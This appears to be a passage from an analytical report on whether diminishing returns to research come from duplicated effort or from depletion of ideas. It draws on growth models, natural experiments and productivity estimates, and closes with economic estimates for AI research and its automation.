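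Citations are a poor measure of progress, though. A stable list of classics may mean only that the early papers described methods that everyone still uses. A new result can spread through textbooks or software without earning many citations, and researchers may cite a famous paper out of habit while relying on a recent one. A large subject may consist of many specialities that share some classics but each have their own important new papers. This study shows fairly clearly how attention was distributed among papers, but less clearly how much knowledge the fields lost.

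If limited attention is the problem, large fields should contain useful results that hardly anyone has followed up, and better ways to search the literature should raise output. We would have no reason to expect either from depletion alone. As a small example of overlooked results, some Erdős problems labelled open already had published solutions.

### Better tools

Past research also helps later researchers. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, a meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. This would fit a φ between 0 and 1, which means that past work helps on balance but each addition helps less than the one before.

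In structural biology, past work has made later researchers more productive. AlphaFold2 is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank over several decades. Each structure solved left one fewer for later researchers to solve, but together they made it possible to predict more than 200 million others. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have made these predictions freely available.

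Predictions also help researchers interpret new experiments. Researchers often need an approximate model of a protein to work out its shape from X-ray data, because the data alone do not determine it. They used to rely on the known structure of a similar protein, which was not always available. Now they can often start from a prediction.

Google DeepMind's account of AlphaFold2's first five years cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these were more likely to be unlike any known structure. If AlphaFold2 had only used up research problems, its users should have had fewer structures left to work on.

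The figure does not measure how much AlphaFold2 raised output in the whole field, because researchers chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more productive or more ambitious anyway. A new experimental structure may also be less useful than before, because a good prediction is enough for some purposes. The value of a laboratory's work could therefore rise by less than 40% even if it produces 40% more structures.

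New tools should cause sudden improvements in the fields that can use them, even old and crowded ones. Most of the other causes change gradually, as a field grows or accumulates results.

### More ideas to combine

Later researchers can combine old ideas into new ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled research as combining existing ideas in pairs, some of which produce further ideas. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Weitzman concluded that people would eventually have far more promising combinations than they could develop, and that progress would then depend on how much effort they could put into developing them.

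More combinations don't guarantee much better ones. Suppose the value of each pair of ideas is random, with an average of 1, and high values are exponentially rare. The best of m pairs is then worth about ln(m) + 0.58 on average. That is about 4.4 with 10 ideas, 5.8 with 20, and 7.2 with 40. Each doubling of the number of ideas adds about 1.4, so the value of the best pair again grows logarithmically, even though there are always more combinations to try.

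The outlook is better if researchers can combine any number of ideas. With n ideas, there are about 2^n combinations, and the value of the best one rises in proportion to n. Charles Jones reaches a related result in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. But 40 ideas make about a trillion combinations, so researchers would need a way to recognise the good ones without trying them all.

If new ideas come from recombining old ones, fields can gain from merging. Two separate fields with 20 ideas each have 190 possible pairs apiece, or 380 in total. If their members start reading each other's work, there are 780 possible pairs, with no new ideas or researchers. The burden of knowledge limits this gain, because people who have spent years on one field may not have time to learn another.

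### Problems that lead to new problems

Solving a field's problems may uncover new ones, including some that researchers could not have reached or even known about before. For example, nobody could ask how DNA copies itself before someone had identified DNA. People who argue that a field runs out of problems often leave this out and treat its problems as a fixed set.

Suppose a field starts with M open problems, and each solution reveals b new ones of similar difficulty on average. If b is below 1, the field will eventually solve

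M / (1 − b)

problems in total. Starting with 100, it will solve 200 if b is 0.5 and 1,000 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, it need never run out. Returns can still diminish if the new problems are harder than the old ones, just as a deeper mine costs more to work.

New problems can also reduce crowding by giving researchers more separate places to work. The model by Nunn and colleagues has a single line of steps, but they suspect that real knowledge branches like a tree. If 400 researchers divide equally among four independent branches, each branch advances about 8 steps per unit of time, for a total of about 32. On a single line, the same 400 researchers would advance only 16.

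The number of people who can usefully work at once may therefore increase as a field matures. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about forecasts of automated AI research. Many forecasts assume that each doubling of research effort speeds progress by a constant proportion, however much effort there already is. The essay argues that forecasters also need to know how quickly technology increases the amount of effort people can use at once.

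If a field has a fixed set of problems, its founders have the most to choose from. But if solving one problem makes others reachable, as in mining, the founders may have had few problems they could work on, and a breakthrough should be followed by a burst of work that was impossible before. A neglected field might also stay small because nobody has solved the problem that would open up work for others.

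### Fields that are too small

Some fields have too few people to work well. Evidence from research groups suggests how size might help. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*, analysed ratings from the Research Assessment Exercise, a national review of British university research. The average quality of work rose linearly with group size up to a certain point, then rose more slowly or levelled off.

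When average quality rises as a group grows, each newcomer adds more than the average to the total. Suppose quality per person in a group of N people is 10 + N, up to a limit of 20. Four people have an average of 14 and a total of 56. With a fifth, the average is 15 and the total is 75, so the newcomer has added 19. The newcomer may be no better than the others, but everyone does better work with one more colleague. Beyond ten people, the average stays at 20 and each newcomer adds 20. Returns are then constant, so a levelling-off in average quality is not yet a sign of diminishing returns.

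Kenna and Berche contrast this with the Ringelmann effect, in which people contribute less as their team grows, mostly because they lose motivation. In their own data, quality improved more slowly but did not fall.

Causation could also run the other way, since departments that do good work may find it easier to hire. Kenna and Berche reply that this would not explain why the pattern changes at a particular size. Their reply is reasonable, but easier hiring could still account for part of the slope below that size.

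Someone in a department of three may have thousands of colleagues elsewhere in their field. But the members of a very small field, who might all work in one department of twenty, may have nobody to check their proofs, maintain shared data or train students, and a single retirement can end a line of work. These problems fit the suggestion by 80,000 Hours that returns may increase until about a hundred people work on an issue, but evidence about departments can't confirm that number.

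When a field is below the minimum size it needs to work well, the marginal return from adding a researcher is higher than the average return, whereas crowding makes it lower. Someone who compares fields by results per researcher would therefore underestimate what a newcomer could add to the smallest one. Moving there alone might still be a poor choice if the field would remain too small to work well. If ten people agreed to move together, each could achieve much more than they would have by moving alone.

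## Can evidence separate duplication from depletion?

The number of people doing research has grown much faster than most measures of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the two in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They mostly measured progress as a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage rise in a crop's yield, and divided it by the effective number of researchers to get what they call research productivity. If 1,000 researchers raise yields by 2% a year, and forty years later it takes 10,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

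For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. The result estimates how many researchers the money could have hired, rather than counting the researchers employed.

### How far research productivity fell

In their best-known case, computer chips, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning percentage growth per researcher, therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

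For crops, the measured change in research productivity depends on which research one counts. Between 1969 and 2009, research productivity for corn fell by about 10% a year counting only work on improving the seeds, and by about 6% a year counting work on protecting the plants as well. For cotton, it fell on the narrower count but rose slightly on the broader one.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per unit of research effort fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. For cancer and heart disease, they compared the years of life saved by lower death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

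Research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved about every 13 years. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* explains that the country therefore had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

These cases are not a random sample. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but they could not work out whose research to count, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. They dropped other cases for the same reason. The problem is worst in young fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts near zero and so grows much faster than a broad one.

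### Does the fall come from using percentages?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on this measure but questions whether it should be the benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in forty years, and so does the number of transistors that each year's progress adds to a chip of a given size. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds nearly 60,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did forty years earlier. Research productivity can therefore be said to have fallen sharply or risen enormously, depending on whether it is measured by percentage growth in density or by the number of transistors added.

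Bloom and colleagues had good reason to use percentages, because they were testing growth models like Romer's, which set φ at 1. Their figures are strong evidence against those models, but don't by themselves show that φ is below 0.

Research productivity across the whole economy also falls when one measures progress in absolute amounts. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15%. At those rates, total factor productivity and its absolute annual gain both rose to about 2.5 times their starting levels, while inputs rose about 27-fold. The absolute gain per researcher therefore fell by a factor of about 11. The medical figures don't depend on percentages either, because they count drugs and years of life.

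Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure the amount of knowledge more directly. They treated papers as a network joined by citations and calculated how much the network's structure reduces uncertainty, counting a greater reduction as more knowledge. They applied this index to 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose roughly linearly, so each new paper added less to it, on average, than earlier papers had.

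The index relies on citations and ignores the papers' content, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet widely accepted. As a check, they looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no clear change in how long they took to prove. This is weak support for steady progress because it leaves out unproved conjectures.

### Why a steady trend fits both explanations

Even a perfect measure of knowledge would not show why output per researcher fell. To see this, divide both sides of the knowledge production function by A. The growth rate of knowledge, g_A, is then

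g_A = ν · S^λ · A^(φ−1).

If g_A is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too. When φ is below 1, the term A^(φ−1) shrinks as knowledge grows, and the number of researchers has to grow just fast enough to compensate. With g_S as the growth rate of researchers, this requires λ · g_S = (1 − φ) · g_A, or

g_A / g_S = λ / (1 − φ).

The data provide only the two growth rates, which determine the ratio on the right but not λ or φ separately. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and knowledge by 1%. The ratio is then 0.25, which fits λ = 1 and φ = −3, meaning no crowding but strong depletion. It fits λ = 0.25 and φ = 0 equally well, meaning strong crowding, with past work making discovery neither harder nor easier.

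A funder who doubled the number of researchers overnight would soon notice the difference. The next table compares the results with what would have happened without the doubling, assuming that the number of researchers keeps growing by 4% a year from the higher level.

| Effect of doubling researchers | λ = 1, φ = −3 | λ = 0.25, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge per year, at first | +100% | +19% |
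| Stock of knowledge after 10 years | +7.4% | +1.8% |
| Stock of knowledge after 50 years | +17% | +7.4% |
| Stock of knowledge eventually | +19% | +19% |

Without crowding, the extra researchers produce a lot at first but use up the easier problems sooner, so their advantage shrinks. If there is crowding, they never produce much more, but what they add doesn't make later work harder. In the long run, the stock of knowledge is higher by the same factor, 2^0.25, in both cases. A long record of smooth growth mostly reflects the long run, where the two explanations give the same result.

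The ratio g_A/g_S can still rule some things out, because φ is negative in this equation only if λ is greater than that ratio. For the American economy, it is about 0.27. If crowding were as mild as the counts of duplicated projects suggest, with λ at 0.93, φ would be about −2.4, and depletion would be severe. If λ were 0.27, φ would be 0. For chips, the ratio is about 5. If more researchers don't make one another more productive, λ is at most 1, so φ must be at least 0.8. This means that when progress is measured by transistor counts, past work has helped later researchers, whatever the amount of crowding.

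### The unit of knowledge changes φ but not λ

Anyone who wants to know whether φ is negative has to say what A is. Jones and Williams let A stand for the number of product designs in the economy. In their typical calibration, a 1% rise in the number of designs raises productivity by only about 0.2%, so designs have to grow much faster than productivity. They calculate which value of φ would fit the data for each possible value of λ:

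| Assumed λ | φ if A counts designs | φ if A is productivity itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 0.46 | −1.78 |

The last column applies the ratio formula to the same growth rates, 3.47% a year for research spending and 1.25% for productivity. If λ is 1, past designs make it easier to produce another design, but past productivity gains make it harder to produce another gain of the same size. These results are compatible because researchers may find new designs more easily than before while each design raises productivity less.

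The value of λ is the same in both columns. If doubling the number of researchers at one moment doubles the rate at which designs appear, it also doubles the rate at which productivity rises. The extent of crowding is therefore better defined than the extent of depletion, at least within this equation.

Research output can also be measured in patents. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* compares rich countries by the number of US patents granted to their inventors. A country's research productivity rose in proportion to its stock of earlier ideas, which implies a φ of 1. This is far from the estimates based on productivity, but a trivial improvement and a major invention each count as one patent. A country could therefore keep producing more patents per researcher while the average patent became less useful.

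### Can better statistics help?

Real growth is never perfectly smooth. If the number of researchers sometimes jumps while the stock of knowledge doesn't, the jumps should reveal λ. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho looked for this information in the American data that Bloom and colleagues used.

They found hardly any. Research inputs and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. For the purpose of estimating λ and φ separately, the usable number of observations is roughly

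67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3.4.

The 67 years of data are therefore worth about as much as three or four years in which inputs and productivity varied independently.

Erdil and colleagues then fitted a version of the production function that allows for random shocks. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from severe crowding to researchers helping one another. Their best estimate of 1 − φ was 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. They estimated the ratio of λ to 1 − φ much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, provided that λ is above zero.

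That proviso matters because when they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, 6 gave a negative λ, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. They could not statistically reject a λ of zero, so the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all. This is more likely because the measure is poor, or because productivity responds to too many other things, than because research is useless.

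Total factor productivity is a poor measure of knowledge in the short run. It fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983, although technical knowledge presumably did not shrink. It is also distorted by any errors in the figures for output, labour and capital. For China between 1978 and 2004, one estimate of its growth is 3.6% a year and another is near zero, mostly because they use different figures for national output.

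Erdil and colleagues conclude that the finding of falling research productivity in the US economy is reliable if one accepts Bloom and colleagues' measures and assumes that λ is 1, or at least well above zero. The data don't support that assumption. More elaborate methods can make better use of good data, but they can't separate duplication from depletion here because inputs and outputs have nearly always risen together.

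### Where estimates of λ come from

Many economists assume a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues, for example, set it at 1 when they estimate depletion for the whole economy. If the true value is lower than the assumed one, the estimate of depletion includes some crowding.

Jones and Williams tried to do better by comparing the average return on research with the marginal return. Industry spent about 2.2% of private business output on research and development, and productivity grew by about 1.25% a year. If research caused all of that growth, each dollar of research spending added an average of 1.25/2.2, or 57 cents, to yearly output. Studies that compared industries had found that an extra dollar of research added at least 30 cents. In the production function, the marginal return is λ times the average, so

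λ = 30/57 ≈ 0.53.

Jones and Williams treat this as a plausible lower bound, because the true return on an extra dollar may well be higher than 30 cents and official figures probably leave out some research. Including government-funded research raises spending to 3.1% of output, lowers the average return to 40 cents, and gives a λ of about 0.74.

The method works even when growth is steady, but it requires the 30 cents to be a true marginal return. Industries with unusually good opportunities may both spend more on research and grow faster. Comparing industries would then exaggerate the return on an extra dollar and make the estimate of λ too high. But if something other than research caused part of the growth in productivity, the average return is below 57 cents and the estimate of λ is too low.

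Jones and Williams also mention Samuel Kortum's estimate of about 0.2, but they doubt it. Kortum used a different model and relied on patents, whose number showed no clear trend during most of the twentieth century. If the number of patents hardly responded to a large increase in research, λ would look very low, but changes in the propensity to patent could also make it look low.

The range from 0.2 to 1 is wide enough to change whether the economy should spend more on research. In Jones and Williams's typical calibration, the economy already spends almost exactly the right share of its output on research if λ is 0.25. It should spend about 1.7 times as much if λ is 0.5, and about 2.6 times as much if λ is 1.

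A low λ may also reflect a shortage of equipment. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how American patent applications depended on researchers and the capital they use, such as laboratories and instruments. They found an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that researchers and equipment are complements, so extra researchers can't easily make up for missing equipment. For example, doubling the staff of a laboratory with one microscope would raise output by much less than doubling both the staff and the microscopes. This counts as crowding if λ applies to the number of researchers, but it involves no duplication, and a funder can prevent it by buying more equipment.

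### What a sudden change should reveal

A better test would change the number of researchers suddenly, hold everything else constant, and then reverse the change. Suppose a field of ten researchers grows to forty for five years and then shrinks back to ten. The next table uses the two invented fields from the start of the report, one with crowding only (λ = 0.5, φ = 0) and one with depletion only (λ = 1, φ = −1, and a starting stock of 10).

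| New knowledge per year | Crowding only | Depletion only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers, before the surge | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Forty researchers, as the surge begins | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Ten researchers, after the surge ends | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| Ten researchers at the same date, if no surge had happened | 3.2 | 0.71 |

Crowding lowers productivity only while the extra people are present, whereas depletion has no effect at first but lowers the productivity of everyone who comes later.

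A few times in history, fields have suddenly gained or lost people in ways that researchers neither planned nor expected. These events are more informative than smooth trends because the number of people in a field changed faster than the difficulty of its problems could have. But arrivals and departures change more than headcount, because people bring knowledge with them, compete for jobs, and influence what others work on. A study may also measure only the output of incumbents, those already in the field, and miss the change in the field's total output.

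### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and many settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses the fact that these emigrants were spread unevenly across fields. Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong in some areas, such as differential equations, and had published much less in others that were popular in America.

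Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians before and after 1992, based on whether their earlier work overlapped heavily with Soviet research. Those whose work did became less productive relative to the others. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write exceptionally influential papers.

The drop in the Americans' output looks like strong crowding, but it leaves out the émigrés' papers, which roughly filled the gap. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much. If a field gains researchers and its total output stays the same, the marginal return is close to zero, even if the newcomers are excellent.

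Fixed numbers of jobs and journal pages could produce this result even if no one repeated anyone else's work. Suppose a country has 100 university posts for mathematicians, and each holder publishes two papers a year. Ten émigrés win posts that Americans would otherwise have held, and the ten Americans leave research. The incumbents' output falls from 200 papers to 180, the émigrés add 20, and the total is still 200. The number of active researchers hasn't risen, so we can't infer anything about λ from the flat total, which reflects only the fixed number of posts. Likewise, if journals don't publish more papers, one more good proof mostly displaces a slightly worse one, and a count of papers won't reflect the improvement.

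The newcomers also brought decades of results that few Americans knew. Some of these must have answered questions Americans were still working on, so part of the incumbents' loss may have come from sudden depletion. Other results would have given the incumbents new methods. Their arrival changed both S and A, and the change in publications reflects the combined effect.

American totals also leave out what happened elsewhere. A mathematician who moved from Moscow to Boston and kept publishing added to America's output but not necessarily to the world's. If lack of pay would have forced that person to give up mathematics in Russia, the world gained even if America's total stayed the same.

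### German Jewish chemists

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included university professors. Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies how the chemists among them affected American patenting, using data from 1920 to 1970.

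"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" compares patenting by American inventors in the research fields of German chemists who came to America with their patenting in the fields of other German chemists. The comparison is fairer because German chemists had worked in both groups of fields. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

The émigrés might have found places in America most easily if they worked in fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser, Voena and Waldinger therefore repeated the analysis using the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they reached America, because the dismissals did not depend on the prospects of American industry. They again found a substantial increase.

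The 31% increase is in the output of whole fields. Moser, Voena and Waldinger also followed individual inventors and found that those already in a field did not become more productive. The increase came from new American inventors whom the émigrés attracted to the field. Incumbents did not lose much either, which is hard to reconcile with severe crowding. To calculate λ, however, one would have to compare the rise in patents with the rise in total research effort in these fields, including the work of the new inventors.

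Some of the recruits may have come from other areas of chemistry, which would reduce the gain for chemistry as a whole. Suppose two fields each produce 100 patents a year, and inventors responsible for ten of those patents move from one field to the other. The first field now produces 90 and the second 110, which is 22% more, although the total is still 200. Someone comparing the two fields can't tell such a move from new research without knowing where the recruits came from.

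The chemists' experience probably differed from the mathematicians' because industry could expand. A chemical company that learns a profitable new technique can build another laboratory and staff it, while a mathematics department usually has to wait for a colleague to retire before it can hire. The émigré chemists also brought expertise that was scarce in America, and they could pass it on to students and colleagues. If these are the reasons, the two studies are consistent with each other, because the effect of newcomers who bring knowledge depends on whether the field's resources can grow to accommodate them.

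### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the opposite change, the loss of researchers, using the unexpected deaths of 112 leading life scientists during their careers. The scientists' coauthors had a lasting fall of 5–8% in publications, adjusted for quality. If crowding were the main way scientists affected one another, the deaths should have made the coauthors more productive. The fall was larger for coauthors who had worked on similar ideas, which suggests that the dead scientists had been an important source of ideas for them.

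But this study measures the output of collaborators, who had the most to lose when a star died. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at everyone who published in the small subfields where 452 eminent life scientists had worked before their deaths. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose stars had survived.

Collaborators published less in these subfields, as the earlier study would suggest, but scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more. Their articles drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership.

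Whether the subfield's total output rises depends on how much of it the collaborators had produced. If they had written 20 of every 100 articles, an 8.6% rise in everyone else's output would add about 7 articles, so the total would grow unless the collaborators' output fell by more than about a third. If they had written half of the articles, a 9% fall in their output would cancel everyone else's gain.

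Ordinary crowding can't easily explain a rise of 8.6%. When one person leaves a field of 100 and λ is 0.5, the average output of the remaining 99 should rise by only about 0.5%. Even if a whole laboratory of ten left, the average would rise by only about 5%. Most of a star's former colleagues also stay in science, so the field loses far fewer than ten competitors.

*Gatekeeping*, in which established scientists control who can publish or get funding in a field, is a better explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Few of the stars were running the relevant journals or grant committees when they died, so they can't have kept many outsiders away by rejecting their papers. But outsiders were slower to enter when the star's close collaborators held such positions, or when the subfield was a tightly connected group. Outsiders may also have stayed away because they expected an established group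 to receive their work badly, even if nobody would have blocked it.

The table compares whose output each study measured.

| Study | Sudden change | Incumbents | The field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borjas and Doran | Soviet mathematicians arrive | Output fell where their work overlapped | Little change in America's total |
| Moser, Voena and Waldinger | German Jewish chemists arrive | Little change per inventor | American patents up 31% relative to other fields |
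| Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang | 112 star scientists die | Collaborators' output fell by 5–8% | No estimate |
| Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin | 452 star scientists die | Collaborators' output fell | Outsiders' output rose by 8.6%, and their articles were often highly cited |

In the second column of results, one arrival left a field's output unchanged and another raised it a great deal. A single value of λ can't describe both unless the model also accounts for the number of posts and laboratories and what the newcomers knew. None of these studies counted how often two people had reached the same result, so even the fall in American mathematicians' output is not an estimate of duplication. To measure duplication, someone would have to examine the work the Americans gave up and check whether the émigrés had already done it.

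## Do these effects hold in AI research?

AI research is useful for testing these effects because its workforce has grown quickly, much of its output is public, and researchers can measure part of its progress by how much computing power a fixed task requires.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough draws so many researchers to one approach that few other ideas remain in use for the next breakthrough to build on. This differs from ordinary depletion, in which easy problems run out because people have solved them. Their examples of breakthroughs are AlexNet (an image-recognition system from 2012), the Transformer (a neural-network design from 2017), and the large language models that grew out of the Transformer.

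### Where computer scientists work

Lu and colleagues measured attention by taking ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that appear often in that abstract but rarely in others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when every keyword is equally common, to nearly 1, when a few keywords account for almost all occurrences. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more unequal, and their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

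Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. This growth alone could raise the keyword coefficient, because AI's vocabulary would become more common even if AI researchers' interests were as varied as before.

Lu and colleagues also labelled each author "AI", "systems" or "theory" for each year they published, according to where most of their papers fell. Of 918,862 changes of label, 53.81% were moves into AI. Many changes would end in AI anyway because it is so large a part of the field, but moves out of AI can make up at most the other 46.19%. There were therefore at least 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it.

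The labels are rough. The AI category includes work on QR codes and image encryption, so a security researcher who started encrypting images would count as having moved into AI. An author who published only one paper a year could change labels with each paper.

Concentration is also different from duplication. Of two papers with the keyword "transformer", one may be about translation and the other about protein structure, and two teams can repeat each other's work on a topic that nobody else studies. Moving to a popular area can even reduce duplication if the area has enough open problems. In the random-choice model, 100 researchers with 100 problems solve about 63. If they move to an area with 1,000 problems, they solve about 95.

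Growth may also have weakened peer review. In 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and that conferences struggle to match papers with experts. If so, a larger field might produce less reliable work even without duplication. However, the sample contains only one conference before 2021, and most of the others enter in 2023 or later, so some of the decline may reflect changes in which conferences were sampled.

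### Do new nouns measure new ideas?

The claim that ideas run out depends on a different measure, in which each noun in a title or abstract stands for an idea. A noun counts as new in the first year that at least ten papers use it, if at least ten also use it the next year. It counts as dead after three years in which it fails this test.

The share of new nouns surged after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then fell both times. Lu and colleagues fitted the number of nouns in use to a curve that rises towards a ceiling and may later decline. The number fell modestly below the ceiling after AlexNet and much further below it after the Transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after the arrival of AlphaFold and of cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to image frozen molecules.

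Counting nouns is a poor way to measure ideas. It would miss the Transformer's central mechanism, because "attention" was an ordinary word long before it became the mechanism's name, but it could count the name of a new dataset as an idea. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases and with different noun-finding software, so the pattern is less likely to depend on one program.

The ten-paper threshold is a bigger problem, because it becomes easier to reach as the field grows. A word used in one of every 20,000 papers would appear in five papers if the field published 100,000 a year, but in twenty if it published 400,000. Part of a surge in new nouns could therefore come from growth in the number of papers.

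The data for comparing the cycles are also sparse. Lu and colleagues estimated the curve's six adjustable parameters separately for each cycle, but the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values. A curve this flexible can fit so few points well even if the theory behind it is wrong. The latest years are hard to judge because the data end in December 2025 and a noun counts only if it is still in use a year later. Lu and colleagues accept that the period since 2022 is too short to draw a definite conclusion about language models.

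Even if the pattern is real, it may be reversible in a way that solving a problem is not. A noun that has fallen out of use can return if enough people use it again, and some neglected ideas could too if researchers left the dominant approach.

The measured efficiency of AI systems shows little sign of the slowdown we would expect if the narrowing had already exhausted AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match AlexNet's performance has fallen about threefold a year, and that one estimate for modern systems is sixfold. It attributes most of this to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. But many more people now work on these improvements, so progress could stay steady even if each person contributes less.

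### Progress per unit of research effort

Tamay Besiroglu made an early attempt to find out whether research productivity was falling in subfields of machine learning. In later estimates, Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises Epoch AI's results using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In the knowledge production function, r equals λ/(1 − φ), the ratio that can be estimated from smooth growth. The last two columns of the table show what each estimate of r would imply about past work if λ were 1 or 0.4.

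| Area | Estimate of r | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and Boolean satisfiability programs check whether a logical formula can be true. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and Epoch AI measured how little training data it needs. Image recognition is the most relevant to current AI research, but its estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4.

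φ is positive in most rows, so past work helps later research on balance if we measure knowledge by efficiency. But φ is below 1 in every row, so each researcher's percentage contribution still falls as efficiency improves.

Forethought uses r to ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software. If a single AI system writes one research paper a month and its first two papers double its efficiency, the same computers can then run two copies. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months.

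Progress speeds up in the second case, even though each doubling takes more work than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that improvements can require more and more effort yet arrive sooner if the available effort grows fast enough. The dividing line between progress speeding up and slowing down is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Accelerating progress would therefore not show that returns to research had stopped diminishing.

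### Researchers or computers?

Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition uses the number of researchers as a measure of research effort. This is risky because AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments, and the computing power available to them has also grown.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for work other than the final training of its models.

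Counting only researchers makes research look more productive, because it attributes to them gains that came partly from better-equipped experiments. To use invented figures, suppose that each year efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles, and computing power grows 3.3-fold. If researchers are the only input, r is ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, research effort grows about 2.6-fold, and r is about 1.2.

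More computing power may also provide new easy problems. Forethought suggests that researchers could have been solving the easiest problems at each new scale of hardware, since some methods work only in large systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that fits this idea, which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small systems but 2.5-fold for the largest. If computing power stopped growing, using up the easy problems might therefore lower returns faster than the historical record suggests.

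On the other hand, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same computers. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Forethought's initial best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the estimate for image recognition because it also allows for improvements made after the main stage of training and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for computing power. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and automated research could either speed up or slow down within the final range.

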